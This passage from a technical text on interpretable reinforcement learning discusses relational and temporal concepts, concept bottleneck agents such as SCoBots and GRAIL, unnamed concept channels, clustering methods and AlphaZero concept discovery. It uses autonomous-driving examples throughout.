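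An earlier experiment in the thesis involves a change that no concept shows. In a small grid world, lava that used to destroy the agent became harmless and opened a shortcut, but it looked the same. An agent with a world model made of symbolic rules adapted after about 83,000 steps. An ordinary PPO agent needed about 139,000, and DreamerV2, an agent with a neural world model, had not found the shortcut after 2.5 million. Its world model kept predicting that lava was deadly, so its policy kept the agent too far away to learn otherwise. Symbolic rules were not essential, since the PPO agent found the shortcut without them. When the change was to which key opened a door, DreamerV2 adapted faster than the rule-based agent.

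The rule-based agent resumes learning when a rule makes the wrong prediction twice in a row. A car could use a similar check on the slippery road, but it would detect the loss of grip only when the car braked hard and slowed down less than its model predicted. The tyres can provide up to 3.9 m/s² of braking there and 6.9 m/s² on the dry road, so in the simple friction model, gentle braking at 3 m/s² produces the same result on both.

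## Several objects moving over time

None of the six street concepts compares two other road users, and none refers to an earlier moment. Adding finer distance categories and a friction concept would not change that. Yet a driver approaching the stopped bus watches how the cyclist, the bus and the pedestrian move in relation to each other, and remembers what they did a few seconds ago.

### What a single frame leaves out

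At its current speed, the car reaches the cyclist in 2 seconds. If the cyclist rode at 12 m/s instead of 5 m/s, the car would take 6.7 seconds. In both cases, the concept "close to cyclist" has the value 1 and a photograph would show the same gap. The cases differ in closing speed, which involves two road users and at least two moments.

Suppose the pedestrian walks behind the bus and stays out of sight for two seconds. "Pedestrian at kerb" switches to 0 as soon as she leaves the cameras' view, although the car covers 30 of the 45 m to the bus in that time. A useful concept would have to draw on earlier observations, for example "a pedestrian went behind the bus and has not come out".

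The order of events can matter too. At an all-way stop, the driver who arrived first goes first, but a single frame of two cars waiting at their lines doesn't show which one arrived first.

A *relational concept* is a concept about two or more objects, such as "the van is ahead of the cyclist" or "the cyclist is yielding to the bus". In theory, the state contains everything needed to evaluate such a concept, even what each driver intends. But the car has only its observations, and earlier frames are often the best evidence for what the current frame doesn't show.

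Some systems therefore use several frames. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a vision-language model receives a short series of recent camera images and describes the current risk in a sentence. In *Concept Gridlock*, each phrase describes only one frame, and the network that combines the phrases over time produces features that have no names.

### Counting the statements

Suppose there are twelve road users on the street, including the car. Each can be related to the eleven others, which gives 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. The order matters because "the bus is yielding to the cyclist" and "the cyclist is yielding to the bus" require different actions. With five relations, a full description has 660 yes-or-no statements per frame, or 6,600 over ten frames. Doubling the number of road users to 24 raises the count per frame to 2,760. A single relation among three road users, such as "the cyclist is between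 the bus and the car", would add 1,320 statements per frame for the original twelve.

An engineer could keep only those statements whose subject is the car, which would leave 11 × 5 = 55 statements. But this would remove "the bus is closing in on the cyclist", even though the bus may be about to push the cyclist into the car's path.

People avoid long lists by using words like "any". The rule "slow down if any vehicle is closing in on any cyclist" stays the same length however many road users there are. *Relational reinforcement learning*, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces back to work from 2001, uses this idea. It represents the environment as objects and relations so that a policy can apply to new combinations of them.

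The rule is short, but the system has to check it for every pair. If each of the 132 pairs had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would apply the rule wrongly in 1 − 0.99¹³² ≈ 73% of frames. Checking only pairs of a vehicle and a cyclist would reduce false alarms, but a predictor that seems accurate for one pair can still be too unreliable for a crowded street.

### Relations as a second bottleneck

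SCoBots, or Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, choose actions from relations between objects. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the policy into three functions,

π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))),

which run one after the other:

1. The object extractor ω turns recent frames into a list of objects. Each entry contains the object's class, size, colour and orientation, along with its current and previous positions.
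2. The relation extractor μ applies a fixed set of functions to the list. They calculate values such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the velocity of one. Most of the results are continuous numbers, so they avoid the sharp cut points of yes-or-no concepts.
3. The action selector ρ chooses an action from these numbers. A small neural network first learns to do this through reinforcement learning. An algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, which compares one number with a threshold at each branch.

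In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. An engineer can follow the path through the tree to the action.

Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots in nine Atari games, with three training runs for each. In the "guided" version, they removed objects, properties and relations they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards. The table compares the guided and unguided versions with a policy that receives pixels.

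| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel policy | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
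| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The better SCoBots version beat the pixel policy in every game except Freeway, where it scored slightly lower, but the pixel policies were fairly weak. All agents trained on 20 million frames, a tenth as many as Blüml and colleagues used, in a version of the games that randomly repeats some actions. With an older version and different settings, the same kind of pixel policy scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix.

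Guidance made the agent worse in Boxing, where Delfosse and colleagues had removed the previous positions and all speeds and velocities. Without these, the agent could no longer calculate how its opponent was moving. They had also removed other properties, so the missing motion information may not explain the whole drop in performance.

Motion also mattered in Skiing. The first extra reward depended only on the horizontal distances to a gate's two flags, which did not distinguish skiing through the gate from standing in it. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for downhill speed.

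To find out whether the relations were necessary, they trained agents that received only the objects and their properties. The networks did significantly worse in one game, Seaquest, but the decision trees did worse in six. A network can subtract the car's position from the cyclist's to get the gap, but a tree tests one number at a time, so it would need many branches to approximate "the gap is less than 20 m" from two separate positions. The relations contain no new information, but they present the existing information in a form that a short tree can use and a person can read.

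### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues inspected the decision tree for Pong and found that it moved the agent's paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. Across 100,000 frames, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable signal.

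They then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBots and the pixel policies fell to the level of random play. The attention maps of the pixel policies had not revealed the problem.

To correct this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the object list and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

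A similar shortcut in a car would be harder to remove. Suppose a policy drives off when the car in the next lane does, instead of when the traffic light turns green. An engineer can't delete the other car from the object list, because the policy has to avoid hitting it. SCoBots also let an engineer stop applying one function to one pair of objects. But a network can recalculate the missing relation if the positions remain in the list, as the test without relations showed. The engineer would have to test the new policy by varying when the other car moves.

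Relations made the shortcut visible, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that masking out everything except the objects in the pictures partly prevented it without any symbolic relations. A list of relations also does not rule out shortcuts in general. In the altered Atari games, Blüml and colleagues measured the smallest overall drop for SCoBots, but it was still 20%.

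### Who supplies the objects and relations

In these experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects from the game's memory, so the SCoBots did not have to find them in the images. People wrote the relation functions and chose which to keep for each game. Delfosse and colleagues note that some parts of a game, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, do not fit into a list of objects. Lanes and junctions pose a similar problem in driving, since "yielding to" depends on the road layout as well as on the two road users.

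The SCoBots experiments simulated imperfect detection by dropping 5% of objects at random and shifting positions by a few pixels. The neural version of SCoBots handled these errors in every game except Kangaroo. But independent errors are much easier to handle than a bus that blocks the view of a pedestrian for two seconds. At ten frames per second, random drops would hide the same pedestrian for that long with a probability of 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

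Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory readout with a network that learns to find objects without labels, and the tree with a set of if-then rules. In Pong, the best agent with learned objects scored 14.4, close to the 15.0 of the best rule-based agent with exact objects, but the other three configurations with learned objects scored below zero. In Boxing, the best scores were 51.8 with learned objects and 91.2 with exact ones. In Skiing, the detector correctly identified only about four out of five objects and often mistook trees for the skier. Grandien and colleagues did not train a policy for Skiing because it is hard to learn which actions earned the reward in that game.

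Their rules were also hard to read because there were many of them, their conditions were long, and several rules with different actions could apply at once. Naming every relation therefore doesn't guarantee a readable policy.

Motion adds another source of error, because the system has to recognise the same object in successive frames. If it confuses a pedestrian with another one 2 m away, and the frames are a tenth of a second apart, it calculates a speed of 20 m/s for someone who is standing still. Grandien and colleagues used a simple tracking algorithm to match objects between frames.

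Disappearing objects also cause difficulty. The relation extractor reserves a fixed number of places for each class, fills them with the objects nearest to the player and discards the rest. It represents missing objects with zeros, so the description would lose the position of a pedestrian behind the bus just when the car most needs an estimate of it. The zeros are also ambiguous, because zero can be a real value, such as the sideways distance to someone directly ahead.

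### What "left of" means in each game

Even a simple relation may have to be defined differently in each environment. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders between platforms to reach her joey. "Left of the ladder" is useful to her only if she is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, where the player rescues divers underwater, "left of the diver" applies at any depth. In Skiing, the skier has to compare her position with the middle of the next gate before reaching the gate.

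In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns these definitions. For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, scaled to the size of the screen, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions using rules that a language model wrote in advance, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder".

Reward alone does not fix the meaning of the words, and the agent could even learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. A language model, either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, therefore writes a short program with a generic definition of each relation. Training compares the learned relation with this hint at 49 × 49 offsets and minimises

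L = L_RL + (1 − κt/T) c L_hint.

Here L_hint measures the disagreement with the hint, c sets its weight, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The hint's influence fades to zero by the end of training if κ is 1 and stays constant if κ is 0.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the relations in simplified games without enemies. In these games, the rules alone determined the agent's actions, and the agent was rewarded only for major achievements. The table gives the average scores for two of these simplified games.

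| Method | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel policy | 1,045 | 453 |
| Relations written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned relations, no hints | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's hints | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's hints | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the hints nor the reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts' definitions. In Seaquest, the agent did almost as well without hints, so a good score there is weak evidence that its relations mean what their names suggest. In Skiing, learning improved on Claude's definitions but not on GPT-4o's.

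The results in the full games were mixed. Shindo and colleagues kept the learned relations fixed, brought back the enemies and added a neural policy that receives pixels. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's hints had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent using the expert relations. In Seaquest, the agent using the expert relations had the highest score, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o's hints completed 1.05 such rescues per episode. The relations explain only part of what these agents do, because the final action is a weighted mixture of the rules and the pixel policy.

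The learned relations take only offsets as input, so they cannot distinguish an approaching enemy from one moving away. In Seaquest, where enemies cross the screen sideways, "close by enemy" spread out horizontally, which accounts for the usual direction of movement but not for the speed of a particular enemy. A road relation with the same inputs would give the same value for a cyclist riding at 5 m/s and one at 12 m/s if both were at the same offset.

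Other relations were wrong. In some runs, "left of the ladder" became active for a ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" favoured the top platform even for lower ladders, probably because the reward for reaching the top was so large.

During training in Kangaroo, the agent reached its goal more often as its relations moved away from the hints. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean roughly "to the left and still uphill of the flag", which is where the skier should start to steer. A relation learned this way describes partly where things are and partly what the agent should do about them. GRAIL still depends on OCAtari for the objects and on outside sources for the list of relations and the rules. Shindo and colleagues mention driving only as future work.

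### Concepts that depend on the agent's next moves

Some concepts depend directly on what the agent will do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied two of them in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. Both concepts are defined for each square of the 8 × 8 board. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction.

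Nobody can label these concepts from the board alone. Suppose two routes lead to a box, and one policy takes the shorter route while another takes the longer one. The same square on the same board then has different labels for the two policies. Bush and colleagues point out that the labels are known only after the agent has played the whole episode. The concept is a function c(s, π) of both the state and the policy. If the agent has a memory, as theirs does, the label also depends on what the memory contains.

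To test whether the agent represented these concepts, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations from 3,000 episodes. The probes for a single square received only the 32 activations at that square's position in a layer, yet they predicted the agent's future moves much better than probes that received the board. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as if the agent used the extra time to improve a plan.

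To check that the agent used this information, they also changed the activations. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, for changes to each of the network's three layers.

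| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently uses these representations to choose its moves. But Sokoban is an unusually good place to look for plans because the agent receives an exact symbolic board, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and each action always has the same result. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

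### "The gap I am about to take"

Suppose the car needs six seconds in the oncoming lane to pass the bus. The oncoming traffic leaves a seven-second gap now and a twelve-second gap a little later. Both gaps are part of the state, and anyone who knows the cars' positions and speeds can calculate them. A bold policy takes the first gap and a cautious one waits for the second, so which one is "the gap I am about to take" depends on the policy. That makes it a concept of the kind Bush and colleagues describe.

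The gap that the policy will take would be difficult to put into a concept bottleneck, because the concept predictor g would have to predict a choice that f, the part of the policy that chooses actions from the concepts, has not yet made. The correct labels would also change as f learned. LICORICE trains its predictor on labels from all rounds so far. This works for "close to cyclist", but a gap label from an early round would record what an earlier, perhaps much bolder, policy chose.

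Labels based on what happened later are also less reliable on a road than in Sokoban. If the car starts to pull out and an oncoming driver speeds up, the car may have to drop back and take the second gap. The recording then shows the car taking the second gap, although the policy was about to take the first. Labels for "the cyclist will yield to the bus" have the same problem because they depend on how two other people behave.

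A policy might respond to distances and speeds ten times a second until pulling out becomes the best action, without representing which gap it will take. Engineers could test for such a representation in a simulator with the method from Sokoban. They would train a probe to predict which gap the car takes, add the vector for the later gap to the activations, and observe whether the car waits.

When a planner scores complete trajectories, as the one under CW-Net does, the chosen trajectory already shows which gap the car plans to enter, so no probe is needed. The concept "I am waiting for the second gap" only describes that plan. A passenger who asks why the car didn't take the first gap needs a different concept, such as "the first gap leaves only one second to spare".

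### A limit of language or of vocabulary size

Most of these concepts are easy to put into words, such as "a pedestrian went behind the bus two seconds ago" or "I am about to take the second gap". The first example lacks a system that remembers the pedestrian, and the second lacks a reliable source of labels. Even the order of events can be described with a small vocabulary. Allen's interval algebra, which Shindo and colleagues cite as a precursor of their work, needs only 13 relations, such as "before" and "during", to cover every way two periods of time can be arranged.

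A long list of statements does not necessarily contain more information than a short one. In two dimensions, a position and a velocity make four numbers per road user, or 48 for all twelve, and these determine every distance and closing speed on the street. A policy could drive well with those numbers, but a passenger could not use them and needs the two or three statements out of 660 that mattered for this decision. The difficulty is therefore mostly the number of statements and the need to select from them. Combinations make the selection harder, since the 6,600 statements from ten frames form almost 22 million pairs.

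The region that GRAIL learned for "left of the flag" comes closer to a limit of language. Its truth values fade towards its edges, and the skier's action depends on its shape, which "to the left and still uphill" describes only roughly. The region has two dimensions, so a person can at least look at it as a map. A driving policy could learn a similar region over the positions and velocities of three road users, but that region would have twelve dimensions and could not be drawn. More relations would approximate its boundary more closely, but a passenger could not be told in a short phrase which side of the boundary the car is on.

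## Adding channels without names

When no short phrase captures why the car should brake, designers can let the policy use extra numbers that have no names. If r is a function that turns the observation into k such numbers, the policy becomes

π(s) = f(g(s), r(s)),

where g still predicts the named concepts. The k extra units form a *soft concept channel*, also called a residual channel.

The six street concepts describe a cyclist 24 m ahead and one 12 m ahead identically. An extra unit could have the value 0.2 in the first scene and 0.9 in the second, and f could learn to brake only in the second. The abstraction error from this pair disappears because the policy's full input now differs. But a passenger who sees only the named concepts would read the same description in both scenes and still not know why the car braked in only one.

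### Two meanings of "soft"

Researchers also call a named concept "soft" when its value is a probability such as 0.9 instead of 0 or 1. CW-Net's named concepts are soft in this sense, but they differ from extra units, which start without names.

A policy can be soft because it passes on probabilities for concepts or because it has unnamed units, and it can do either without the other. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy "hard" if it has no unnamed units (k = 0) and "soft" if it has some (k > 0). Even their hard policies pass on probabilities for concepts with separate categories. From here on, "hard" and "soft" refer only to the absence or presence of unnamed units.

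### Hard and soft policies in a game of tag

Zabounidis and colleagues tested both kinds in a game between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders try to stop them. A robot can tag a nearby opponent in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. Only the defenders learned. The attackers approached along the left or right side, or moved at random.

The defenders' policy receives the position, velocity, orientation and status of every robot. The five concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, which strategy the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the angle and distance to each opponent. The hard policy has all five, while the soft policy has only the first three, so its unnamed units have to carry any information it needs about angles and distances. With two robots per team, the soft policy has 9 concept units and 23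 unnamed ones.

Training uses a version of PPO for teams and the joint loss L = L_RL + λL_C, with λ = 10. L_C is squared error for angles and distances. For the other concepts it is focal loss, a variant of logarithmic loss designed for categories that occur at very different rates. L_C does not cover the unnamed units, so they are not trained to match any label.

Zabounidis and colleagues discourage these units from duplicating the concepts by applying *whitening*, a transformation that removes correlations between all units in the layer. More steps of their iterative method tended to destabilise training, so they use only two, which can leave some correlation. Uncorrelated units can also still depend on each other. For example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x and x² have zero correlation, even though x determines x².

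The table shows how often the defenders won in simulation. The policy without concepts has 128 unnamed units in the same layer.

| Robots per team | Hard, five concepts | Hard, three concepts | Soft, three concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 23% | 51% | 19% |
| 3 | 74% | 27% | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 78% | not reported | 32% | 31% |

With three concepts, adding the unnamed units roughly doubled the win rate, from 23% to 51% and from 27% to 55%. But each average comes from two training runs, and with two robots per team, the soft policy's standard deviation was 35 percentage points. One run must have won roughly four games in five and the other about one in five.

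The unnamed units also did worse than the two named concepts they replaced, although the observations contain everything needed to calculate angles and distances. Extra capacity alone is evidently not enough, since the policy with 128 unnamed units and no concepts had the lowest win rate in every row. Concept labels train the network directly, whereas a reward at the end of a game provides little information about which quantities would have been useful. Adding a missing concept was therefore much more effective in this game than adding unnamed units, but this requires someone to know which concept is missing and be able to label it.

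### Corrections that cannot reach an unnamed unit

Zabounidis and colleagues then ran the two-robot policies on real robots without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, but the robots accelerated and turned differently from the simulated ones. The hard policy's win rate fell to 25% and the soft policy's to 10%. The policy without concepts won 35% of its games by driving in circles and constantly trying to tag.

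Replacing the concept predictions with correct values at every step had very different effects on the two policies:

| Policy | Concepts corrected | Win rate on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | none | 25% |
| Hard | range, strategy and target | 20% |
| Hard | angle and distance | 80% |
| Hard | all five | 95% |
| Soft | none | 10% |
| Soft | range, strategy and target | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 games, so chance could easily explain the soft policy's drop from two wins to none, but not the rise from 25% to 95%.

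The experiment doesn't show that unnamed units always make interventions useless, because it didn't test a soft policy that had named units for all the important concepts and used the unnamed ones only for minor details. Correcting only range, strategy and target did not improve the hard policy either. It also needed the right angles and distances, which have their own units in the hard policy and can be overwritten there. In the soft policy, any information about them was in the unnamed units, and nobody knows which numbers to write into those.

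Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that interpretability and the effect of interventions both decline as k grows, but they did not vary k to test this. They note that their inputs were low-dimensional. They expect the method to work with images, since concept models come from computer vision, but describe this as an open question.

### Unnamed concepts on driving images

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, did use camera images from cars. They trained their network on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning, to predict which of four actions were appropriate: going forward, stopping, moving left or moving right. The network received only the last frame of each video and never controlled a car.

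The network has 21 named concepts, such as "traffic light is green", and 9 unnamed ones. Its score for an action is a weighted sum of all 30 values,

f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θ₃₀(x)c₃₀(x),

where x is the image, cᵢ a concept value and θᵢ its weight. Training minimises four errors together:

1. The first is the error in the predicted actions.
2. The second is the error in the named concepts, measured against their labels.
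3. The third comes from an additional network, the discriminator. It receives concept values together with features from either the same image or a different one, and has to tell which. This encourages the concepts to retain information that is specific to the image.
4. The fourth keeps the weights meaningful. When a concept value changes slightly, the score should change by about that concept's weight times the change.

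Training makes the unnamed concepts encode whatever helps predict the action and identify the image, but it doesn't require them to match ideas that people have.

The weights θ also depend on the image, so information can reach the action through them as well as through the concepts. This makes the model less strict than an ordinary bottleneck. If an engineer overwrites the concept "traffic light is green", the weights are still computed from the original image. Part of the improvement over an ordinary bottleneck could come from these weights rather than from the nine extra units.

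On the driving images, the mean F1 score for actions rose from 0.610 with an ordinary bottleneck to 0.658. Most of the gain was in the two sideways actions, which rose from 0.43 to 0.53 and from 0.48 to 0.55, while "stop" rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. The named concepts also improved, from a mean F1 of 0.292 to 0.342. Sawada and Nakamura attribute a similar improvement in another test to the larger layer, which lets the network separate named from unnamed information. A mean F1 of 0.342 is still poor, so the named part of the explanation would often be wrong.

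That other test used the bird images from Koh and colleagues' experiments. Adding 16 unnamed units to the 112 named attributes reduced the error in identifying species from 19.9% to 18.3%, and adding 144 reduced it to 17.7%. That nearly matches the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues reported for an ordinary network.

Sawada and Nakamura also replaced some of the named bird attributes with the same number of unnamed units. Accuracy barely changed, but the units as a whole matched the original attributes less and less well. If the unnamed units had relearned the missing attributes, the match would have stayed the same. They evidently encoded other information that was just as useful for the task. An engineer who removes "wing colour" from the vocabulary therefore cannot expect an unnamed unit to relearn it.

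Sawada and Nakamura produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a unit. In the driving examples, the maps for the "obstacle: car" and "traffic light is red" units highlighted suitable regions. The map for one unnamed unit highlighted a traffic sign, the traffic signals and the cars ahead. They describe such units as entangled sets of concepts that people can understand, and regard separating those concepts as an open problem.

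The maps for the named concepts depended heavily on which network processed the image first. They looked sensible when that network had been pre-trained to detect objects in street scenes. When a general image classifier replaced it, the maps no longer matched the concepts' names, and the mean concept F1 dropped to 0.16. Even a sensible map only shows where a unit responds, so a unit that highlights a cyclist could represent the cyclist's distance, speed or jacket colour.

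### Clusters of a policy's own features

Other methods have no named concepts at the start and look for groups in what a trained policy has already learned. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, did this for Go on a 7 × 7 board. A trained network converts each board position s into a list of 128 numbers, h(s). A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, then finds 64 central points μ₁ to μ₆₄ in a large sample of these lists. Each position belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre,

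c(s) = argminₖ ‖h(s) − μₖ‖.

A new policy receives only the cluster's number and selects a move. This is a strict bottleneck with at most 64 different descriptions, but none of them has a name.

To test whether the clusters matter, Pravetz replaced the cluster number in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. A high figure is expected because the cluster number is the new policy's only input. The result confirms that different clusters lead to different moves, but not that a cluster corresponds to anything a player would recognise.

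In a second, more informative test, Pravetz had the agent play a random legal move whenever a position fell in cluster 16. This cluster covers 15.4% of positions, and the win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same for cluster 47, the most common cluster with 33% of positions, reduced the win rate only to 90.6%. An explanation that listed the concepts a policy uses most often would put cluster 47 first and could overlook cluster 16, which has a larger effect on the win rate.

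However, high win rates are weak evidence of good concepts here. In another experiment, a faulty method matched every cluster of one agent to the same cluster of the other. The resulting policy had no information about the position and always preferred the same move, yet it won 97.2% of its games against the same opponent, a Go program designed for a much larger board.

Pravetz does not name the clusters and mentions descriptions in ordinary language only as a direction for future research. A person could try to name cluster 16 by looking for what many of its positions have in common. But the clusters change when K-means starts from different random points. The agreement between repeated runs was 0.21, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Another measure suggests that the runs share much of their broad structure, but a name chosen for a cluster in one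 run may not fit any cluster in the next.

The method failed in the Atari game Breakout. A policy that earned 15.1 points per life fell to 0.3, the same as random play, when it could use only the cluster number. Pravetz attributes this to K-means grouping frames that look similar but require opposite actions, because the right action depends on how the ball is moving. The same problem arises on a street when two cyclists are equally far away but ride at different speeds. Concepts defined by a policy's own features can still lose the distinctions needed to choose an action if the grouping ignores the value of the actions.

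### Names assigned after training

The method in *Escaping Local Views*, called ELV, does assign names, but only once training is over. It controls teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent has 16 concept slots, which it fills from its observations and its memory of earlier ones. For every slot, the network calculates a vector for "present", c⁺, another for "absent", c⁻, and a probability p. The content of the slot is the mixture

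c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

During training, a decoder must reconstruct the agent's observation from the slots, without labels specifying what each slot should stand for. Researchers can then measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each feature, such as the data about the third enemy. An optimisation program assigns each feature to a different slot to maximise the total strength of these effects.

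In a battle of three units against five enemies, this procedure named 11 of the 16 slots. For each named slot, the experimenters fixed p at 0 or 1 and played ten games. Without intervention, the team won every game.

| Name of the slot | Win rate with p = 0 | Win rate with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Own state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
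| Enemy 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Enemy 4 | 60% | 70% |
| Previous action | 60% | 90% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Unit type | 80% | 70% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

The large drops show that the policy depends on these slots. The small drops may be due to chance, since a team with a 90% chance of winning each game has a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

It is less certain that the names are right. All five enemies are of the same type, yet fixing p at 0 for enemy 3 loses every game, while doing so for enemy 5 loses only three in ten. Enemy 3 may have a special role because of where it starts. But the slot could also carry information about the whole battle and be labeled enemy 3 only because the matching assigned that feature to it. The matching gives every feature a slot, even if the strongest available link is weak or the slot affects several features.

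The slots also have a lot of room for other information. Each contains 16 numbers, so together they hold 256, although the network calculates them from a memory state of only 64 numbers. The "absent" vector comes from the same memory state, so setting p to 0 replaces one set of 16 numbers with another that may also depend on the enemy, rather than erasing the agent's information about that enemy.

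One recorded game supports the name "enemy 1". The value of p for this slot fell as the enemy moved away, rose when it came back and dropped sharply when it died. More games of this kind, with the other enemies moving independently, would be a stronger test than the matching alone.

Naming is also easier here than it would be with a camera, because the observation is already a list with entries such as "enemy 3", and the procedure selects a name from that list. With pixels, the same calculation would link a slot to parts of the image, and a person would have to work out what those parts have in common. An object list from a car's perception system would avoid this problem, but it would limit the names to the listed objects and properties. A learned combination of gap, closing speed and road curvature would be named after only one of the three.

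### What the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach those concepts without naming them.

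They define a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations. AlphaZero examines possible continuations of a game before it moves. From each of these searches, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, with activations zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ after t moves. They then looked for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to a chosen depth.

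Such a vector describes something that is at least as strong throughout the better plan as in the worse one or, for plans that avoid something, at most as strong. The concept therefore applies to a sequence of positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, contrasts this with static concepts, such as "located on the highway" for a car.

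Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, and it eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for these concepts just as well as activations from AlphaZero's games. Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters, so the people in the study saw a small and favourable selection.

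Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each received puzzles for three or four concepts. They first solved four positions per concept without help, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. They never saw a label or description of a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
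|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

One puzzle shows why a phrase is hard to find. AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which it will soon have to retreat, in order to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position. Several moves later, this weakness allows a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it would retreat to.

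The grandmaster could explain each step in words afterwards, but it is difficult to say what this position has in common with the others for the same concept, where the pieces and moves are different. Schut and colleagues describe another concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" but warn that labels oversimplify. Describing a new idea in existing words also makes it resemble old ones, and Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

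The grandmasters may have improved because they learned that the puzzles reward surprising moves, rather than because they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely in players who routinely search for such moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the matter. The tests with the weaker version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison. Training on the concept positions improved its play more than training on random positions did, even when it was tested on random positions. The examples may therefore teach good general lessons as well as one concept.

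Even so, the study makes it plausible that people can learn to use a pattern they can't name, so a concept without a name isn't necessarily beyond human understanding.

### What a driver could use

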